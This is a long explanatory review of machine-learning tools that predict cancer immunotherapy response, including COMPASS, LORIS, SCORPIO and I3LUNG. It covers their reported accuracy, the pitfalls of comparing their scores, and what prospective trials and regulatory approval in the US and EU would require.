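A larger lung cancer study, from the I3LUNG project, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. It enrolled 2,396 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer at six centres in Italy, Germany, Greece, Israel, Spain and the United States, according to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026). The team used clinical, imaging, pathology and genomic data to build two families of models. The simpler family puts all the features into one machine-learning model, while the other uses deep learning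 to extract information from each kind of data before combining it.

UChicago Medicine reports an AUC of 0.77 with clinical and blood data and 0.88 with scans and slides added. *Simple AI beats complex models in lung cancer* (Yesil, 2026), by a physician who works on medical AI, reports that the benefit of combining data in the same study did not carry over to the independent test patients or to outside patients. AUCs in the outside patients ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. The 0.88 therefore probably comes from an earlier stage of development, and a hospital should not expect to match it.

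Chang and colleagues found something similar with a version of LORIS for lung cancer, which uses PD-L1 in place of the cancer type. It had an AUC of 0.77 in about 200 patients. The team that had collected those patients' data got 0.80 with scans, slides and genomic data, but they used cross-validation within the same group, which is an easier test than the one used for LORIS.

The I3LUNG team also tested whether its tool helps doctors. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians judged 100 real cases, first without the AI and then with it. UChicago Medicine says that the physicians' "sensitivity" for finding responders rose from an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87. Sensitivity and AUC are different measures, but the improvement is large on either. The non-specialists improved most, and the physicians agreed with one another more often with the AI.

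According to Yesil, this tool used only clinical and blood data. The doctors who used it scored higher than the 0.77 such models reached alone. Perhaps combining the doctors' judgment with the model's predictions corrected mistakes in both, or the 100 cases were easier than average. Part of the gain may also come from the doctors seeing each case a second time.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

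A reader could easily line up the published figures and pick a winner:

| Model | Outcome | Patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS (York re-run) | Response | Eight cohorts, averaged | AUC 0.71 |
| LORIS | Response | 515, mixed cancers | AUC 0.75 |
| SCORPIO | Survival | 2,511, mixed cancers | AUC 0.76 |
| SCORPIO | Response or prolonged stability | Same test groups | AUC 0.64–0.71 |
| Path-IO | Survival | Lung cancer test cohort | C-index 0.63 |
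| I3LUNG | Response or survival | Outside lung cancer patients | AUC 0.55–0.72 |

The two SCORPIO rows show why this doesn't work. With the same model and test groups, changing the outcome from survival to clinical benefit lowered the AUC by 5 to 12 points, which is as large as most of the differences between models. "Clinical benefit" also counts prolonged stable disease as a success, while COMPASS and LORIS count it as a failure.

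The mix of cancers in a test group also affects AUC. For example, if 40 of 100 patients with one cancer respond and 10 of 100 with another do, a model that uses only cancer type has an AUC of 0.70 across all 200 patients, although it does no better than chance within each cancer. This could not have raised COMPASS's AUCs in York, where each cohort had a single cancer, but LORIS's 0.75 comes from a mixed group. Removing cancer type from LORIS lowered its performance only slightly, but mutation counts also differ between cancers and may carry some of the same information.

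Accuracy and precision also depend on the response rate, which ranged from 13.5 to 39 percent in the LORIS cohorts. Response rates can differ even between two studies of the same cancer and treatment. *AI Model May Predict Immunotherapy Responses in Advanced NSCLC* (Conroy, 2025) gives rates of 26 percent in the American patients and 28 percent in the European patients used for Deep-IO, another slide-reading model. A gap that small would hardly affect a comparison, but few pairs of studies are so well matched.

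In a news report, Reynolds gives SCORPIO's performance as 72 to 76 percent, which appears to be an AUC written as a percentage. It can't be compared with an accuracy figure, such as COMPASS's 76.5 percent in lung adenocarcinoma.

Ranking the models would require testing them on the same patients. COMPASS's developers and the York and UNSW groups compared its accuracy with that of other gene-activity models, not with that of SCORPIO, LORIS or Path-IO. A wider comparison is difficult with the existing datasets because Chang and colleagues had no RNA data for their patients, and clinical details were recorded inconsistently in COMPASS's cohorts.

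### What each model requires

None of these sources reports a price or turnaround time, so the cost and turnaround entries below are rough judgements based on the materials each model needs.

| Model | Sample needed | Cost | Turnaround | Cancers covered | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORPIO | Routine blood sample | Low | Short | 21 in the study | Overall importance of blood and clinical factors |
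| LORIS | Blood and tumour DNA | Moderate; low if the mutation count exists | Depends on DNA sequencing | 16 in the formula | Full formula |
| Path-IO | Existing diagnostic slide | Low to moderate | Time to scan the slide | Non-small-cell lung | Tissue niches |
| I3LUNG, simpler tool | Routine blood sample | Low | Short | Non-small-cell lung | Explainable AI output |
| COMPASS | Tumour tissue for RNA | High | Depends on RNA sequencing | 33 accepted; response data for seven | Concepts, signatures and genes |

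Cost is a barrier even for LORIS. Chowell told Reynolds that insurance often doesn't cover mutation tests, which is why the SCORPIO team left out the mutation count. The National Cancer Institute's *NIH scientists develop AI tool to predict how cancer patients will respond* calls molecular sequencing data expensive and says that hospitals don't routinely collect them.

A doctor can check every step of LORIS, but knowing that low albumin lowered a patient's score does not suggest why the tumour might resist treatment. COMPASS's concepts suggest a possible mechanism, though researchers have yet to confirm most of them. This advantage may not justify the cost of sequencing for a hospital that only wants to know whether to give a drug.

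### Does gene activity add information?

Eytan Ruppin, who helped to lead the LORIS work, told Reynolds that predictions from routine blood tests may be reaching a plateau because tumours are complicated. If so, progress would have to come from other data. The best evidence on whether RNA data can help comes from *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction for first-line* (Captier, Lerousseau and colleagues, 2025), which studied 317 patients with metastatic non-small-cell lung cancer at the Institut Curie in Paris. All of them received pembrolizumab as their first treatment, 196 with chemotherapy.

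The team turned each patient's data into 30 clinical features, 30 from scans, 134 from slides and 34 from bulk RNA sequencing. It trained a separate model on each kind of data and combined the predictions in different ways, including averaging. To test the models, it split the patients into ten groups, predicted outcomes in each group using models trained on the other nine, and repeated this 100 times. The comparison used only the 80 patients who had all four kinds of data.

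For death within a year, which the researchers could assess in 77 of the 80, these were the best AUCs:

| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Slides | 0.56 |
| Scans | 0.62 |
| Clinical | 0.73 |
| RNA | 0.75 |
| Clinical, RNA and scans combined | 0.81 |

RNA alone predicted about as well as clinical data alone, so that result does not justify paying for sequencing. Combining the two worked better, which suggests that RNA and clinical records contain different information. For survival over the whole follow-up, the C-index was 0.67 for clinical data, 0.69 for RNA and 0.75 for both together.

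The RNA-based prediction disagreed with the combined prediction in 20 of the 77 patients. The combined prediction was right in 14 of these cases and the RNA-based one in six. Some patients had high activity of NRAS, a cancer gene that the model linked to a poor outlook, but good albumin levels or favourable scans corrected the prediction.

But the figure of 0.81 is probably too high. It comes from averaging tree-based models, and the tree-based clinical model had an AUC of 0.59; the clinical model that reached 0.73 was linear. If the three tree-based scores followed bell curves and contained entirely separate information, their best combination should reach about 0.78. A higher figure suggests some luck, which is likely when researchers try every combination and report the best. The team had no outside patients to test it on, and in I3LUNG the gain from scans and slides disappeared in outside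 patients.

The benefit was also smaller for predicting tumour growth within six months, an outcome closer to what COMPASS predicts. Clinical data, slides and RNA each had an AUC of 0.61, and averaging their predictions raised it to 0.67. Gene activity may predict how long a patient will live better than it predicts whether the drug will control the tumour.

In a larger group of 265 patients, some with missing data, Captier and colleagues compared a clinical score with one that also used slides and RNA. With either score, 14 percent of the patients ranked in the low-risk quarter died within a year. Of those ranked in the high-risk quarter, 52 percent died with the combined score and 40 percent with the clinical one. The added data helped to identify patients who would do badly, but not those who would do well.

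Captier and colleagues compared their models with 36 published gene signatures but did not test COMPASS. Their best combination beat all 36 signatures except in predicting six-month growth, where it beat 33. COMPASS uses far more genes than their RNA model and might add more to clinical data, or its extra complexity might make it less reliable in new patients.

Researchers could test whether COMPASS's score improves on the LORIS features by fitting two models to the same patients, one with the LORIS features alone and one that adds the score, and comparing their predictions in a separate group. The Paris cohort has RNA and clinical data for at least 80 patients, enough for a first attempt but too few for a firm answer. Roche's randomised trials of atezolizumab have RNA data for many more patients, and such trials normally record blood counts and earlier treatments too.

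## What prospective evidence and clinical use would require

COMPASS's developers tested it only on patients whose outcomes were already on record. In a prospective study, researchers would finalize the model, score each new patient before treatment, and then wait for the outcomes. No such study of COMPASS had appeared in the news by early December 2026, although a hospital could have registered one without announcing it.

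According to Consultant360, the developers of COMPASS call it an exploratory tool and warn that nobody should use its predictions alone to deny a patient immunotherapy. Zitnik Lab's August 2026 software page lists the model's clinical accuracy as unvalidated. The warning still allows a doctor to consider a low score alongside other evidence, but there are no data yet on how much weight the score deserves.

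### Fixing the test before a trial

*Beyond XAI* lists established frameworks for cancer markers. These frameworks separate analytical validity (whether the laboratory gets the same result each time), clinical validity (whether the result matches what happens to patients) and clinical utility (whether patients do better when doctors use the marker). Nearly all the evidence on COMPASS concerns clinical validity.

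Analytical validity starts with a written procedure for getting from a biopsy to TPM values. Hospitals usually preserve biopsies in formalin, which breaks up RNA, so the procedure has to work on damaged RNA. To test it, a laboratory would sequence the same tumours repeatedly, with different staff, machines and amounts of tissue, and measure how much the scores vary. If repeat scores for one tumour had a standard deviation of 0.05, a patient whose true score is 0.52 would fall below a cut-off of 0.5 about one time in three, while a patient at 0.70 almost never would.

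Different versions of a test can disagree when they reach the clinic. Novacescu and colleagues describe a study in which three commercial PD-L1 staining tests, each read with its own cut-off, gave conflicting results for 12 percent of 197 bladder tumours. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, add that sequencing methods change over time, so a clinic's data may no longer match the data a model learned from. COMPASS learned from 16 cohorts with different origins, so hospitals have no single original assay to copy.

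The next step is to check calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match observed response rates. If the probabilities for 200 patients add up to 80 expected responders and only 60 respond, the ratio of observed to expected responders is 0.75, and the model overestimates the response rate. A second measure, the calibration slope, falls below 1 when high probabilities are too high and low ones too low. Researchers would also run the same samples on two sequencing platforms to compare the scores. They could correct a consistent shift in the scores before the trial, but not a change in how the patients rank.

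The researchers then have to lock one model file, the programs that process the RNA data, and the cut-off. Zitnik Lab's tool already identifies the version fine-tuned on all 16 cohorts by a digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The cut-off is less settled because the lab has suggested several for different purposes.

An inexpensive first step would be a silent study, in which hospitals score new patients with COMPASS but don't show doctors the scores. The study would reveal how often a biopsy yields too little RNA and how long a result takes. It would also help show whether COMPASS ranks new patients as well as it did in York or as badly as it did at UNSW. It couldn't measure clinical utility, because the scores wouldn't affect anyone's treatment.

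### York's error rates applied to 1,000 patients

In the York re-run, Hashim and colleagues measured an average recall of 56.9 percent and an average precision of 48.3 percent. Applied to 1,000 patients with the same response rate as the developers' data, those figures give this result:

| | Would respond | Would not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS predicts response | 174 | 185 | 359 |
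| COMPASS predicts no response | 131 | 510 | 641 |
| All patients | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

If doctors gave a checkpoint inhibitor only to the 359 predicted responders, they would spare 510 people a drug that would not have shrunk their tumours. They would also withhold it from 131 people who would have responded, which is 43 percent of all responders and one in five of the patients not given the drug.

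These numbers are only an illustration, because averages over cohorts need not combine this way. The table implies an accuracy of 68 percent, but York measured 63 percent. If the table used York's recall and accuracy instead of its recall and precision, COMPASS would select 412 patients, 238 of them wrongly. It would miss 131 responders either way, because that number depends only on recall. York's confidence interval for recall suggests that the randomness of training alone could put the number of missed responders anywhere between about 110 and 150.

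### How the threshold depends on the alternative treatment

Whether sparing 510 people justifies missing 131 depends on what all of them would receive instead. Let *p* be a patient's chance of responding. Let *G* be what a responder gains from the checkpoint inhibitor compared with the alternative, and *L* what a non-responder loses by not having the alternative. On average, the checkpoint inhibitor is the better choice when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means when

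*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The gains and losses below are invented figures, in months of life. The last column compares following COMPASS with the best policy that treats all 1,000 patients the same way.

| Alternative | *G* | *L* | Threshold | Best single policy | Effect of following COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little else to offer | 24 | 1 | 4% | Checkpoint inhibitor | About 2,600 months lost |
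| Moderately effective chemotherapy | 18 | 3 | 14% | Checkpoint inhibitor | About 830 months lost |
| Strong alternative | 9 | 6 | 40% | Alternative | About 460 months gained |

In the first two cases, even the predicted non-responders should get the checkpoint inhibitor, because their 20 percent chance of responding is above the threshold. Withholding the drug because of the test result would do harm. With a strong alternative, the threshold lies between the two groups' response rates of 20 and 48 percent, so using the test to choose treatment helps. A lower cut-off could make COMPASS safer in the first two cases, but where little else is available, it would have to identify a group in which fewer than 4 percent respond, and nobody has shown that it can.

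The calculation also leaves out patients with stable disease who gain time from these drugs, and counting them would lower the thresholds further.

Regulators faced this choice in 2018, when early data from two bladder cancer trials showed that patients with low PD-L1 were surviving for less time on pembrolizumab or atezolizumab alone than on platinum-based chemotherapy. Novacescu and colleagues describe how the FDA then restricted both drugs as a first treatment. Patients with low PD-L1 no longer qualified if they could tolerate some form of platinum chemotherapy, which was the better option for them. Patients who could tolerate none lacked that option and still qualified, even if their PD-L1 was low.

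Treatment options also change faster than trials finish. The 2026 guideline of the European Association of Urology recommends pembrolizumab with enfortumab vedotin, an antibody that carries a cell-killing drug into tumour cells, as the standard first treatment for advanced bladder cancer. COMPASS's largest cohort consists of bladder cancer patients who took atezolizumab, which is no longer approved in the United States for advanced bladder cancer, either as a first treatment or after platinum chemotherapy. Before designing a trial, COMPASS's developers would need to choose a treatment decision that doctors still face.

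### What each trial design can answer

Researchers can build a randomised trial around a marker in three ways, and Novacescu and colleagues warn against using the answer from one design as if it came from another. For COMPASS, the designs would look like this:

| Design | Randomisation | Question answered | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Predicted responders only, to checkpoint inhibitor or alternative | Does the drug beat the alternative in predicted responders? | Would predicted non-responders gain as well? |
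| Marker-stratified | Both groups, to checkpoint inhibitor or alternative | Does the drug's effect differ between the groups? | Does using the test improve care in practice? |
| Marker-guided strategy | All patients, to COMPASS-guided or usual treatment | Do patients do better when COMPASS guides treatment? | Was it the marker or the alternative drug that helped? |

IMvigor011, a recent enrichment trial, used a blood test for tumour DNA in patients who had had their bladders removed because of cancer. The investigators randomly assigned 250 patients with a positive test to atezolizumab or placebo, and median survival was 32.8 months on atezolizumab compared with 21.1 on placebo. Another 357 patients tested negative throughout, and 11 percent of them relapsed or died. None of these patients were treated, so the trial provides no evidence on whether atezolizumab would have helped them. An enrichment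 trial of COMPASS would likewise not show whether immunotherapy helps predicted non-responders, which is a serious gap for a model that is supposed to spare non-responders an ineffective drug.

Filling that gap requires also randomising patients predicted not to respond. KEYNOTE-045, which compared pembrolizumab with chemotherapy in bladder cancer, enrolled patients with both high and low PD-L1. In the first analysis, the hazard ratio for death in the low group was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), so it was unclear whether they benefited. With longer follow-up, it was 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95). Doctors who withheld pembrolizumab from these patients because of the first result would have denied them a drug that lengthened survival.

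A strategy trial, which compares test-guided care with usual care, comes closest to the decision a hospital has to make. The DYNAMIC trial did this in stage II colon cancer, using a tumour DNA blood test. Fewer patients in the guided group had chemotherapy after surgery, and their cancers did not return noticeably more often. In a COMPASS trial, everyone in the usual-care group might get a checkpoint inhibitor, while in the guided group only predicted responders would. At York's error rates, about 36 percent of patients would get the same drug whichever group they were in, so including them would make the trial larger without helping researchers evaluate the test.

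The guided group could also do better even if COMPASS assigned its scores at random, because the alternative treatment might be better for everybody. The researchers could guard against this by scoring the usual-care patients too, without telling their doctors, and comparing predicted non-responders who took the checkpoint inhibitor with those who took the alternative. This comparison would be fair because random assignment would determine which treatment they received.

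These requirements are hard to meet. Despite a decade of work on PD-L1, Novacescu and colleagues know of no marker in bladder cancer that has passed either a marker-stratified or a strategy test.

### Choosing trial participants

COMPASS could be useful sooner in trials of new drugs, where ecancer reports that it might help researchers enrol the patients most likely to respond. If COMPASS works as well for a new checkpoint inhibitor as it did in York, a company that wants to study 100 responders would have to treat about 207 patients instead of about 328. To find those 207, it would need to sequence tumours from about 576 patients.

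Mistakes do less harm when COMPASS is used to select patients for a trial than when it guides treatment with approved drugs. A responder wrongly excluded from the trial can still have standard treatment, whereas a patient denied an approved checkpoint inhibitor may lose years of life. Misclassification also doesn't bias the trial's main comparison, because patients are still randomly assigned to receive the new drug or not. If COMPASS turned out to be worthless, the company would have wasted money on sequencing and recruited a roughly ordinary group of patients.

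Stratification requires even less confidence in the model, because everyone eligible enters the trial and researchers use the scores only to give each treatment group a similar share of predicted responders. But if a company enrols only predicted responders and the drug succeeds, the result applies only to them. Regulators may then require the test before patients can receive the drug, and COMPASS would have to meet the standards for a clinical test.

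### The European framework for AI markers

In November 2025 the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published minimum requirements for AI markers, based on four rounds of voting by 37 experts. In *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues sort the markers into three classes. Class A systems automate an existing measurement, such as counting cells that carry PD-L1. Class B systems estimate a known marker from other data, such as a mutation from a tissue slide. Class C systems learn directly from patients' outcomes and are divided into C1 for prognostic markers and C2 for predictive ones.

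COMPASS learned from treatment responses, so it belongs in class C, and a claim that it shows who benefits from checkpoint inhibitors would put it in C2. Some of the requirements apply to all classes and others only to C2:

| Requirement | COMPASS so far |
|---|---|
| Test on entirely independent patients | Three UNSW cohorts, with no clear advantage over chance |
| Comparison with markers in routine use | Survival in one bladder cancer trial |
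| Comparison between at least two treatments, or with a validated predictive marker | No comparison between treatments |
| Calibration | Still needed, according to the developers |
| Evidence in each cancer where doctors would use it | Response data for seven types |

For C2 markers, Aldea and colleagues recommend the treatment-by-marker interaction as the main measure, which would make the accuracy gains that COMPASS's developers emphasise secondary. The model's explanations would also be secondary, because Aldea's panel does not require explainability, though it recommends checking that a model isn't relying on irrelevant features of the data.

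The panel agreed that a marker for a new treatment needs a prospective trial. For standard treatments, which now include many checkpoint inhibitors, a majority thought one might be needed, but they fell short of the 75 percent required for consensus. The framework therefore does not rule out validating markers for standard treatments with data from completed trials. ArteraAI, a prostate cancer test, is an example of this approach. Its developers used biopsy slides from a completed randomised trial to show which men benefited from short-term hormone treatment, and it became the first predictive AI marker in the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. COMPASS's developers could attempt the same with stored RNA data, but they have called for prospective validation, which is a stricter standard.

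COMPASS would still need testing after approval. Aldea and colleagues want hospitals to monitor AI markers automatically and investigate when performance drops or the incoming data change. Yost and colleagues note that separate guidelines cover how a model is reported, its risk of bias and its first use by doctors, so a study can meet one guideline without meeting the others.

### Approval in the United States and the European Union

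A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug as its label directs. On 15 May 2026 the FDA approved both atezolizumab for patients who have tumour DNA in their blood after bladder removal and Signatera CDx as the companion diagnostic to find them. The IMvigor011 trial had tested the drug and the blood test together, but no such trial has tested COMPASS with any drug.

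Aldea and colleagues place class C markers in the FDA's class III, which requires premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. Few AI products for cancer have gone through it. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* counts 146 FDA-authorised AI devices for cancer, of which 142 work with medical images and four are for tumour pathology. Almost all reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, a route that rarely requires prospective data, and validation in a trial was cited for barely 3 percent. An equivalent device would be hard to find for COMPASS, and even if one existed, clearance by that route would provide little evidence of whether COMPASS helps patients.

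A US hospital laboratory might instead offer COMPASS as its own in-house test. Such tests fall under separate federal rules that mainly govern the quality of laboratory work, so patients could receive COMPASS scores before anyone had shown that the scores improve treatment. EU regulations on diagnostic tests and medical devices cover both in-house and commercial tests.

European rules sort diagnostic tests into risk classes A to D, which are separate from ESMO's classes. Aldea and colleagues suggest that markers like COMPASS could fall in D, the highest class, although companion diagnostics are normally in C. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A hospital that let a COMPASS score alone decide who gets immunotherapy could therefore face legal as well as medical problems.

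US and European regulators can also draw different conclusions from the same trial. In CheckMate 274, nivolumab after surgery delayed the return of bladder cancer in the whole group, with a hazard ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.55 in patients with PD-L1 on at least 1 percent of tumour cells. In the rest it was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.08, so the benefit for them was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug for everyone, while the EU approved it only for patients above the PD-L1 cut-off. According to Novacescu and colleagues, the American agency looks for benefit in the whole population that a trial randomised, while the European agency looks for benefit in each group for which it licenses the drug. If a COMPASS trial ended with a similar pattern, European patients might need a high score to get the drug, while American patients could get it without taking the test.
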